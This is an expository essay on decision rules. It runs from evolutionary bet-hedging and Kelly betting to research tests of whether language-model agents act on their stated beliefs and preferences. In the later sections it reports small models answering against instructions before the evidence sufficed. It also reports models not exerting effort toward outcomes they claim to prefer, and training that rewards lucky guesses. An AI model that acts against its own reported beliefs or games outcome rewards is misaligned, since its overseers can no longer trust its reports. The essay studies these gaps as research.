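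## What natural selection pushes a decision rule towards

Natural selection also keeps decision rules that produce good results and discards others, although nobody chooses what counts as a good result. Suppose some birds inherit a tendency to give up on a bush after three empty twigs, and others inherit a tendency to search ten. If the birds that give up early raise more chicks, giving up early becomes more common, whether or not the birds know why. A general result about which rules spread in this way would be what Wentworth calls a selection theorem.

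In biology, a rule's fitness is its tendency to spread. The average number of surviving offspring among individuals who follow the rule is a good measure of fitness in a large population if each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's. This measure can fail badly when a drought or a hard winter affects the whole population at once.

### Fitness and the goals an animal pursues

Animals pursue proximate goals that helped their ancestors leave offspring, such as food, warmth and sex, rather than estimating how many descendants each choice will bring them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner sets the incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows things about the operations that the owner can't see. Similarly, an animal can see where the berries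 are this week, which changes too quickly for selection to build in a response. But it has little direct evidence that a varied diet is good for it in the long run, so it helps to inherit a taste for variety, which reflects what happened to many generations of ancestors.

An animal that wanted offspring and learned from experience how to get them would have too little experience to learn from. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each option once and keeps whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on B a third of the time. Animals born with a preference for A average 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for animals that have settled on an option by experiment. If the two groups started out equal in number, the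 first would be about four times as large as the second after 20 generations.

Proximate goals can stop promoting fitness when conditions change. A taste for sugar was useful when ripe fruit was scarce, but it can shorten lives where sweets are cheap, and contraception lets people have sex without reproducing. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) notes that people sacrifice offspring for other goods. Like the machine that learned to scrap scratched parts, they pursue something that was correlated with success in the past. A person's utility function can therefore differ from fitness even if selection shaped it.

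The levels of satisfaction that guide an animal's choices may not stay fixed. Robson and Robalino describe a model in which the brain can register only a limited number of these levels. The animal makes better choices if the levels are spread over the outcomes it currently faces, so they shift when conditions change. When the available outcomes improved permanently in one simulation, average satisfaction rose sharply and then fell back to where it had started. *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2010) suggests that the solution to an evolutionary design problem may also explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy the results of their choices.

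### When the average misleads

Suppose a plant can produce two types of seed. A risky seed leaves on average 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one. A steady seed leaves on average 1.2 in either. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and every seed in the population gets the same weather. Risky seeds have the higher average across wet and dry years, 1.6, but a lineage that produces only risky seeds will almost certainly die out.

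This is because reproduction multiplies. One wet year and one dry year together change the size of the risky lineage by a factor of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is equivalent to multiplying it by √0.6, or about 0.77, each year. In general, a lineage's long-run growth factor is the geometric mean

G = Π r(s)^p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of a year of type s, r(s) is the average number of offspring per individual in such a year, and Π means that the terms are multiplied together.

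If a lineage makes a fraction f of its seeds risky, its growth factor is

G = √[(1.2 + 1.8f) × (1.2 − f)]

This is highest when f is 4/15, or about 27%. The last column of the table shows what happens to 1,000 plants over 20 years, half of which are wet.

| Lineage | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Growth factor | Plants after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risky | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 6 |
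| All steady | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 38,000 |
| 27% risky | 1.68 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 90,000 |

The expected size of the risky lineage after 20 years is about 12 million plants, but that average depends on a few possible histories with far more wet years than dry ones. The lineage is larger than it started in only about a quarter of histories after 20 years, and in 3% after 100 years.

A common approximation makes the role of variation clearer. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) gives it as

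log G ≈ log(mean) − variance / (2 × mean²)

The approximation correctly gives a growth factor of 1.25 for the 27% mixture, but it gives 1.09 for the all-risky lineage, which would mean growth instead of extinction. It is reliable only when good and bad years don't differ too much.

Biologists call a strategy "bet-hedging" if it accepts a lower average in exchange for a higher geometric mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes two main types. Compared with the all-risky lineage, the steady lineage is a conservative hedger, because all its seeds follow the safe strategy, and the mixed lineage is a diversifying hedger. According to *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, desert annuals similarly keep some of their seeds dormant even when conditions are favourable, so one drought can't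 kill them all.

However, variety among siblings does not by itself establish bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* criticizes researchers for often using the term for any observed variation, without checking whether it lowers average fitness and makes the genotype's success less variable.

### Why individuals seem to toss coins

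A seed can't detect next year's weather in advance. If a gene gives each seed an independent 27% chance of being risky, a large lineage will have close to the best mixture every year. An observer looking at individual seeds would see identical siblings in identical conditions behave differently, apparently at random.

Grafen argues in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that none of these seeds is sacrificing itself for the lineage, though some may seem to be. An individual's long-run contribution depends on its number of offspring relative to the population average. In a population with the best mixture, a risky seed has 3/1.68 = 1.79 times the average in a wet year and 0.2/0.93 = 0.21 times the average in a dry one. A steady seed has 0.71 and 1.29 times the average. Both types average exactly 1 over the two kinds of year, so neither is making a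 sacrifice. If risky seeds became rarer, they would do better than average, and selection would make them more common again.

Grafen also shows that selection does not always penalize variation in an individual's own success. Suppose offspring come in two kinds, one that survives only wet generations and one that survives only dry ones. A mother can divide her effort equally between them, or toss a coin to choose one kind and put all her effort into it. The coin-tosser's number of surviving offspring varies much more. But if every coin-tossing mother tosses her own coin, half of them choose correctly whatever the weather in a very large population, so the coin-tossing genotype does as well as the dividing one. Grafen concludes that the idea of bet-hedging is unhelpful for understanding individuals as decision makers, though he accepts the mathematics of the geometric mean.

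### Growth and survival

The geometric mean describes growth in a large population over a very long time. In a small population, a few bad years can kill everybody. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates organisms of two forms in an environment that switches at random between good and harsh. One form multiplies quickly in good times and dies quickly in harsh ones, and the other is slower at both. A population grew fastest when about 80% of offspring had the fast form, but was least likely to die out when almost none did. When strategies could mutate and compete in populations of up to 100, the average strategy settled between these two mixtures. In larger populations it moved toward the 80% mixture.

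A higher geometric mean doesn't guarantee better odds of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and had a growth factor of 0.95. Those whose growth varied more from year to year were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. All the populations were shrinking in the long run, so their best chance of lasting that long was a run of good years. In another simulation, individuals divided their offspring between a risky habitat and a steady one, and the best division for survival depended on how many generations the population had to last.

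*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) makes the related criticism that maximizing the growth rate implicitly assumes an infinite future. A lineage with a high growth rate can still fall below the number of members it needs to recover. We can therefore identify a single quantity that selection favours only if we specify the conditions, including the population size and the period of interest.

### Shared risks and expected utility

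Taking logarithms turns the growth factor into a familiar kind of sum:

log G = Σ p(s) × log r(s)

If everyone who follows a strategy has the same number of offspring in a given year, the strategy's long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of that number. Selection then favours individuals who choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, with the logarithmic utility function that Bernoulli proposed for money applied to offspring. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, points out that this holds only when all the risk is shared. If each individual's risk is independent and the population is large, selection favours the highest expected number of offspring, which is expected utility maximization with utility equal to the number of offspring. When the two kinds of risk are combined, no utility function that depends only on an individual's own offspring gives the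 choices that selection favours.

Okasha takes an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Under lottery A, one coin toss determines whether everyone in the population has 9 offspring or everyone has 1. Under lottery B, each individual separately has an even chance of having 8.5 offspring or 1. Someone who cares only about their own number of offspring should choose A, because it offers the same chances but a higher maximum. But B makes a large population grow by a factor of 4.75 per generation, while A gives a long-run factor of √9 = 3. If five of ten tosses were good, those who chose B would have about 100 times as many descendants after ten generations as those who chose A.

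Choosing B violates the independence axiom if outcomes are numbers of offspring, but the economist Philip Curry showed that it satisfies the axiom if outcomes are numbers of offspring relative to the population average. Whether selection favours expected utility maximizers therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. Okasha doubts that many organisms could keep track of their relative success, so he finds it plausible that evolution produces creatures that violate the axioms. He cites experiments in which rats violated independence in broadly the same way people do. That fits his view, but a rat might violate independence for many other reasons. Okasha also leaves open whether evolution explains people's particular violations.

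The difference between shared and separate risks also depends on how a species reproduces. Robson and Robalino describe a 2013 model by Robatto and Szentes in which individuals are born and die continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. Shared changes in the growth rate then don't reduce long-run growth, because the long-run rate is the ordinary average of the rates. Later work by Robson and Larry Samuelson found that the difference usually returns if fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in any species that has to mature before breeding.

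Ryan Oprea and Robalino tested whether people dislike shared risks more than separate ones. Each person chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. The person was paid for every box if the laser missed the stack and got nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. People stacked 19.5 on average when playing alone, and took slightly less risk when the same laser also determined the payoffs of 30 others. The drop was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about a fifth of a box, by a simple calculation from the reported change in risk aversion. The theory predicts a drop, but one this small could easily have other causes.

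### The Kelly rule and ergodicity economics

The same mathematics applies to gamblers who reinvest their winnings. Suppose a fair coin raises the value of a stake by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. A player who stakes everything on each toss gains 5% per round on average. After 100 rounds, the mean wealth across players is about 131 times the starting amount, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has only half a percent of their original wealth left. Only about 14% of players have more than they started with.

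In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to bet for the fastest long-run growth. For this coin, his rule is to choose the fraction of wealth f that maximizes

½ × log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ × log(1 − 0.4f)

Wealth grows fastest when the player always stakes 25% of it, which leaves them 86% richer after 50 heads and 50 tails. Like the plant that makes 27% of its seeds risky, this player accepts a lower average in return for faster growth. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, 2023) shows that, in its model, maximizing growth under shared risk is equivalent to choosing a growth-optimal investment portfolio.

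The physicist Ole Peters uses this difference between averages to criticize economics more broadly. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over many people at one time equals its average for one person over a long time. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, and Peters argued in 2019 that economists were wrong to average over parallel possibilities when each person lives through only one. He thinks people should maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time, which leads to logarithmic utility without any assumption about psychology when gains and losses multiply, and to maximizing expected money when they add.

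Economists including Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang rejected this account of their field in 2020. Expected utility theory averages over the possible results of a choice because the person doesn't know which will happen. It doesn't require the two averages to be equal, and it applies to a choice made once as well as to one repeated forever. Its utility function can have whatever shape fits the person's preferences.

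Paul Samuelson had made a similar objection to the Kelly rule decades earlier. In the coin game, someone whose utility is −1/wealth should stake about 12% on each toss, however many tosses remain. Neither this cautious player nor the Kelly player is making a mistake. The Kelly player will almost certainly end up richer if the game lasts long enough, but the cautious player cares more about the cases where that doesn't happen.

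The economists' reply is convincing as a defence of expected utility, since Peters's rule for multiplying wealth is the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. But a lineage of plants has no preferences for a utility function to represent. In a large population where all the plants experience the same weather, the lineage with the highest geometric mean growth rate will eventually outnumber the others. Growth rates can therefore explain why choices that fit logarithmic utility might evolve, but they don't show that anyone ought to choose that way.

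### Woodpeckers and empty logs

In 1984 the ecologist Steven Lima tested how well downy woodpeckers decide when to stop searching a log for food. He drilled 24 holes in each log, left some logs empty, and put food in a fixed number of holes in the others. A woodpecker could tell the two kinds apart only by checking holes, so each empty hole was evidence that it should leave. Lima compared the number of empty holes the birds checked before leaving with the number that would have brought in food fastest.

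| Holes with food in a stocked log | Best number to check | Birds' average |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.3 |

Bayes's rule shows why the best number of empty holes to check before leaving a log depends on how many holes contain food in a stocked log. Suppose half the logs are empty. If stocked logs have food in 12 holes, finding three empty holes lowers the probability that the log is stocked to about 10%. If they have food in only 6, it takes six empty holes to lower it to about 12%. The birds came close to the best policy in both cases, but checked slightly more holes than necessary in all three versions of the experiment.

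Lima's results are good evidence that the birds adjusted to the kind of logs around them. They don't show that a woodpecker calculates probabilities, since a bird that learned by trial and error when to give up on a log in each arrangement would behave the same way.

### Rules suited to past environments

The biologists John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and Tim Fawcett argue that selection produces rules of thumb that worked well across the environments an animal's ancestors lived in. Selection acts on the overall results of a rule, so a simple rule can spread even if it leads to mistakes in some situations. A laboratory experiment may present those situations, or remove a pattern that the rule depends on, making a useful rule look irrational.

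Suppose a woodpecker always leaves a log after finding three empty holes. This is the best rule in a forest where half the logs are empty and the rest have food in 12 of their 24 holes. If the bird is moved to a forest where every log has food in 6 of its 24 holes, the first three holes it checks will be empty 40% of the time, and it will then leave a log that contains food. An experimenter who knew only about the new forest might conclude that the bird was bad at probability.

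In 2013 McNamara, Fawcett and Houston used this approach to explain contrast effects, in which an animal's response to its present conditions depends on its past conditions. In their model, conditions switch between rich and poor, and the animal doesn't know how quickly. An animal that has known mostly poor conditions should work especially hard when food becomes plentiful, because the plenty may soon end. An animal used to plenty should work less hard in a lean period than one that has always known scarcity, because conditions will probably improve. Two animals with the same food supply may therefore behave differently, and both may be using the best rule for the evidence they have.

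The argument is strongest when researchers specify the past environment and derive the behaviour from it, as in this model. Otherwise, almost any mistake could be explained by imagining an environment in which it would have been useful.

### When simple rules win

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that simple rules can make better predictions than complicated ones, even when effort doesn't matter. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it fits the structure of the environment where it is used. One of his examples is take-the-best, a rule that can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. A person using it checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first clue that distinguishes the cities. If that clue is that only one city has a top football team, the person chooses that city and ignores the remaining clues.

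In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as city populations and school dropout rates. They compared it with tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each option, and with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for every clue. Each method learned from half the items in a data set and made predictions about the other half.

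| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but predicted the new data worst. With few examples, it adjusted its weights to accidental patterns that didn't recur. Take-the-best is less able to fit such patterns, so its accuracy fell less on the new data. The differences on new data are small, and with enough examples regression would estimate its weights more accurately.

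One reply is that a heuristic that wins in this way is the solution to a constrained optimization problem. It may be bounded-optimal if the constraint is effort, or close to what a Bayesian with a suitable prior would do if the constraint is a shortage of data. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best and tallying are limiting cases of Bayesian methods with extremely strong priors. When they varied the strength of the prior, a value between the heuristic and ordinary regression usually predicted best, so it was usually better to use all the information and give it less weight than to ignore some of it.

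Gigerenzer answers that this kind of optimization belongs in Savage's small worlds. Outside them, nobody knows which prior is suitable, and people still have to choose a rule. This is a fair point about how people find good rules, but judging those rules still requires a standard. Czerlinski and her colleagues also had to decide what counted as success, choose a set of environments and compare average results across them.

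## Checking an agent against the standard

Anyone who tests a finished machine faces the same choices as Czerlinski and her colleagues, and also needs a policy to compare it with. Suppose a factory buys an inspection machine that ships every part untested. The defect rate is 10%, and the utilities are those in the original table. The owner wants to know how bad the machine is and what is wrong with it.

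### Measuring the shortfall

The machine earns −1 per part. Its regret depends on the comparison policy.

| Comparison policy | Earns per part | Machine's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that never tests | 0 | 1 |
| Best policy with the existing test | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Perfect information about each part | 9 | 10 |

The owner could gain 7.1 per part by installing a better program on the same equipment. The figure of 10 includes another 2.9 that no program could gain with this test, a loss due to the tester's errors rather than the program. The figure of 1 makes the machine look nearly adequate because it leaves out the most useful thing the machine could have done. None of the three figures accounts for useful acts missing from the table.

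Regret also depends on the conditions of the trial. At a defect rate of 1%, the same machine's regret is zero, and at 60% it loses 56 per part compared with scrapping everything. A trial at a single rate would not show this difference.

Chance can hide a small shortfall. The apprentice machine, which scraps a tenth of parts at random, earns 0.61 less per part on average than the best policy. If the designer runs the two on separate batches of 1,000 parts, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.5. This falls to about 0.13 if both handle the same 1,000 parts and receive the same test results. Rare disasters are still hard to detect. A machine that follows the best policy but does 610,000 worth of damage once in a million parts also earns 0.61 less per part on average, and a trial of 1,000 parts would almost certainly miss the damage.

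Outside small problems, nobody can calculate the best policy. The designer can still compare the agent with the best policy anyone has found, which gives a lower bound on its regret. In some artificial tasks the ideal is available. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used games with a hidden answer in which a simulator can calculate the exact posterior after every step. A program that planned with this posterior solved 97.5% of one set of games and all of another. Three small vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, solved between 15% and 27%. The program was given the posterior while the models had to interpret pictures, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the models misread the evidence or used it poorly.

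### Finding the fault

The engineer can start by asking the machine for its estimate of the defect rate. If it reports 1%, shipping untested is the right choice given that estimate, because the expected value per part is 8.9 for shipping and 7.8 for testing. The fault is in its beliefs, and the engineer should find out where the 1% came from. If it reports 10% and still ships untested, the fault is in its goal or in how it combines its goal with its beliefs.

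To tell these apart, the engineer can disconnect the tester, tell the machine each part's probability of being defective, and raise that probability until the machine starts scrapping. A machine with the right utilities should switch at 9.1%. One that switches at 33% is choosing as if a shipped defect meant a loss of only 20. With that utility, shipping untested is the best policy at a 10% defect rate, with an expected utility of 7 against 6.9 for the next best, so the machine's goal explains its behaviour. If the machine switches at 9.1% but still ships everything when it has to rely on its own estimate of 10%, its goal looks right, and the engineer should check whether the estimate ever reaches the part of the program that chooses.

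Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, turn this kind of diagnosis into a formula. They take an agent's estimated beliefs and values and divide its expected shortfall into two parts:

shortfall = [max E(U) − E(U of the chosen act)] + [E(max U) − max E(U)]

Here E is an average over the agent's beliefs, and each maximum is over the available acts. The first bracket is the belief-action gap, what the agent loses by not choosing the act that is best given its beliefs and values. The second is the value of perfect information, what the agent loses by not knowing the true state.

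With the three inspection policies as the available acts, a machine that believes the rate is 10% and ships has a gap of 7.1 and a value of perfect information of 2.9. A machine that believes the rate is 1% has a gap of 0 and a value of perfect information of 1. The sum of the two, 1, is far below this machine's true shortfall of 10 because the formula uses its mistaken belief. The engineer therefore has to check the belief separately.

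### What each test can detect

The usual check on beliefs is calibration. A machine is calibrated if 20% of the parts to which it gives a 20% chance of being defective are defective, and likewise for every other figure. Checking calibration can expose overconfidence, but a calibrated machine's reports may contain little information. If 10% of parts are defective, a machine that reports 10% for every part is perfectly calibrated. A machine that tests each part and reports 50% after a fail and 1.2% after a pass is also perfectly calibrated, and its reports are far more useful. A scoring rule such as the average squared error distinguishes the two, giving 0.09 for the first machine and 0.055 for the second. Neither calibration nor the score shows whether a machine uses its reports when it chooses.

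Consistency tests ask the same question in several ways. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model should assign an investment portfolio the same utility whether it is labelled "A" or "B". *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeats the same question, using questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse contradictory answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models given extra training on a narrow task often did, including on questions about AI safety. Researchers use such models to study misbehaviour, so findings from that research may not apply to more realistic systems.

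Other tests concern how beliefs change. The martingale test, for example, checks whether a system's beliefs drift in a predictable direction. Falck and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 and several other language models in 2024. Chen and colleagues report that all of them failed, though those models are now several generations old. Consistency tests are also limited, because even the machine that ships everything could pass all of them.

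An agent whose preferences run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off. A tester can look for one by offering the agent trades. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler test. It collects a model's choices between pairs of concepts, examines 1,000 groups of three, and treats the resulting score as the rate at which a trader could exploit the model. A model that chose at random would rank three items in a circle a quarter of the time. Circular answers in a survey don't prove that the model would accept the trades, especially if it can foresee where they lead. Failing to find a profitable sequence of trades is also weak evidence that none exists, since the tester can try only some of them. Even an agent that is impossible to exploit may have a thoroughly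 bad goal.

A designer can check how an agent values information by varying the price of the test. An agent that believes the defect rate is 10% should pay up to 7.1, because without the test the best it can do is scrap everything for 0. An agent that believes the rate is 1% should pay nothing, because it would ship the part even after a fail. An agent has a fault if it still tests at a price of 8, or if it reports a rate of 10% but refuses to test at any price. However, the price at which it stops testing doesn't identify the fault. An agent would stop at 0.9 if it believed the rate was 10% but thought a defect cost 20, or if it had the right utilities but believed the rate was about 2.1%.

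### Comparing what an agent reports with what it does

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests of whether an agent's actions agree with the probabilities it reports. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's utilities. The tester asks a model for a probability, separately asks it for a decision about the same case, and then compares both with the truth.

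One test checks whether the decision contains information that the reported probability leaves out. Suppose the inspection machine reports a 10% chance of a defect for every part, but scraps most of the defective ones and very few good ones. Its reports can't be the beliefs behind its choices, because the machine is somehow telling defective parts from good ones. The other test checks whether, as the reported probability of a defect rises, the machine's choices shift toward acts that do relatively well when the part is defective.

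These conditions apply to any agent that approximately maximizes expected utility, including one that chooses with some randomness. Passing the tests shows only that such an agent could have held the reported beliefs and acted the same way. The tests don't measure whether the reported beliefs are accurate, so a machine that sincerely reports 1% and ships can pass even if that figure is wrong. On simplified diagnosis tasks in four areas of medicine, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

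In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number can represent a model's belief across many kinds of question. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some requiring decisions. They inferred one degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

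For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

Smolin and Wilder also worded equivalent decisions in different ways. They might tell a model that it should act if the probability was above one third, that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that would gain 2 points if the event happened and lose 1 otherwise. All three imply the same threshold. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

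These results come from single decisions, and a model's beliefs can change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times, and differences between these pieces of reasoning explained about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. A tester who asks for a belief in one conversation and a decision in another may therefore find that the two disagree, even though the model is consistent within each conversation.

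Okcu and colleagues studied reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves. Across 3,194 decisions, the belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise.

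That result depends on weak estimates. The fitted values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, when there were four possible moves. Other evidence in the study doesn't rely on these estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then tried to move into the wall. Its preferred move changed during reasoning in 682 instances, but the correctness of its reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of them. So most changes in preferred move did not come from correcting a mistake in its reports.

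### Agents that answer too soon

Sin and colleagues use games that allow a more direct test, because the simulator can compute what the evidence supports. In one game, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder hidden under one of four. After it has lifted two without finding the cylinder, the other two are equally likely to hide it. Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible.

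Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and this line named several answers. The three untrained models had been told to wait until the evidence identified the answer, but they gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the set of games. In the cups game, this would mean writing that the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4 and then answering "cup 4".

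These models resemble a machine on the inspection line that reports a 10% defect rate and ships anyway. What a model writes may not include everything that influences its choice, so some of these answers could reflect unstated confidence. The exact posterior shows that any such confidence was unjustified.

Ordinary training on whether the final answer is correct doesn't reliably fix this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer. Sin and colleagues instead scored each action by how likely it would be to be chosen by a teacher that plans with the exact posterior. With two cups left, lifting another cup scores close to 0, and answering scores about −7.4 even if the guess is right. The score doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its line.

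After this training, the models answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their line named several answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three models and three sets of tasks, including two sets not used in training. Training on final answers alone lowered average accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the algorithm.

The agents improved mainly by waiting for sufficient evidence before answering. The table gives the share of episodes in which they did so. For the first two sets, evidence was sufficient if the best answer had a posterior probability of at least 95%. The simulated kitchens have no exact posterior, so evidence there was sufficient if the agent had met every requirement for evidence.

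| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Games like those in training | 8% | 51% |
| Puzzles seen through a small window | 0.4% | 12% |
| Searches in simulated kitchens | 36% | 74% |

Training did not consistently make the models' belief lines more accurate, and each evidence-gathering step was about as informative as before. On games like those in training, gathering more evidence before answering raised accuracy by about 27 points, while worse answers at the same level of evidence lowered it by about 9. Rewarding one of the models only for accurate belief lines produced no gain on any of the three sets of tasks, so better reports alone did not lead to better decisions.

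Training also made two faults more common. The models answered wrongly despite having sufficient evidence in 10–15% of episodes, up from 2–4%, mostly because they misread what they had seen. They also failed to notice when further steps had stopped helping, and on games like those in training they ended 19% of episodes without an answer, up from 7%. They had learned to avoid stopping too early, which is only part of responding well to the value of information.

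These models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the high rates of premature answers may not apply to the most capable systems. Smolin and Wilder's finding that coherence improves with capability gives some reason to expect fewer premature answers from those systems, but their tasks never let a model choose between answering and gathering more information. The training method also needs a simulator with known rules, which a designer rarely has outside games.

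### Do language models have stable preferences?

Beliefs are easier to check than goals, because the tester can often find out whether a belief is true. To check goals, researchers usually start with the agent's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent value systems that emerge with scale. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Mazeika's team took 500 written outcomes and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices.

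A good fit to one set of choices may not extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making outcomes better or worse. For example, if a model prefers a reliable tester to a faster conveyor belt, it should also prefer an even more reliable tester to that belt. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

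| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three models more coherent, and the largest model was not the most coherent. The test counts even a fall from 50% to 48% at a single step as a failure, so these rates don't mean that the models reverse a large share of their preferences. The results still show that choices can look coherent in one survey and less so when the options vary systematically.

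In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the fitted utilities affect anything besides the choices used to find them. They surveyed seven models on four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

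Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since when the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary work. The experiment shows that a well-fitting utility function can fail to predict how hard a model works for the outcomes it ranks highly. It doesn't prove that the preferences have no influence anywhere, because a model might also ignore a promise if it doubts that anyone will keep it.

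A single utility function may also be the wrong description of a model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities to a model playing different characters, such as a slacker or a mathematician, and found a different pattern of preferences for each. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predicted choices about populations, half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas better than a single ranking did. A designer should therefore test the model with the instructions and context it will have in use.

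### Many goals fit the same choices

Even perfectly consistent behaviour does not determine an agent's goal, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any agent. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

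Beliefs add to the ambiguity. Suppose one inspection machine starts with a defect probability of 10% and counts a shipped defect as −100, while another starts with 1% and counts it as −1,100. If L is the size of the loss, a machine with probability p of a defect should ship when

p/(1 − p) × L < 10

The left side is 11.1 for both machines, so both scrap an untested part. Further evidence about the part multiplies p/(1 − p) by the same factor for both, so they also make the same choice after every test result. An observer who sees only which parts they ship therefore cannot tell them apart.

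Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse if the agent may also plan badly. The machine that ships everything might be a perfect planner that wants parts shipped. It might instead want parts scrapped and always choose the worst act by its own standard, or it might ship regardless of what it wants. Explanations like these can be made to fit any behaviour, so watching for longer doesn't rule them out. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because these are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs assumptions about the agent's goals or planning that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

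Every practical method makes some assumptions. Yamin and colleagues assumed that utility depends only on the act and the true state, which rules out utility functions contrived to fit whatever the agent does. Okcu and colleagues assumed that the model compares the squares it could move to next and usually picks one it values highly. If that is wrong, bad planning will look like an odd preference. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the door but kept blundering into a corner would seem to prefer the corner.

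The designer of a machine can often justify stronger assumptions than an outside observer, because the designer may know what the training rewarded and may be able to inspect the program. Very easy choices also help. If a machine can plan at all, it should be able to get the result it prefers when it is certain what will follow from shipping a defective part and from scrapping it. If it ships the part, a strange goal is a more likely explanation than a planning error.

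Changing the problem can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior on the original line. Of the two machines with different beliefs, the first would pay up to 7.1 for the test and the second up to 7.8, provided that both value a unit of cost equally. A clearer method is to show the machines records of many thousands of parts. If both learn from the records, they will converge on a defect rate of 10%. The machine that counts a defect as −100 will then ship parts that pass the test, and the machine that counts it as −1,100 will scrap everything.
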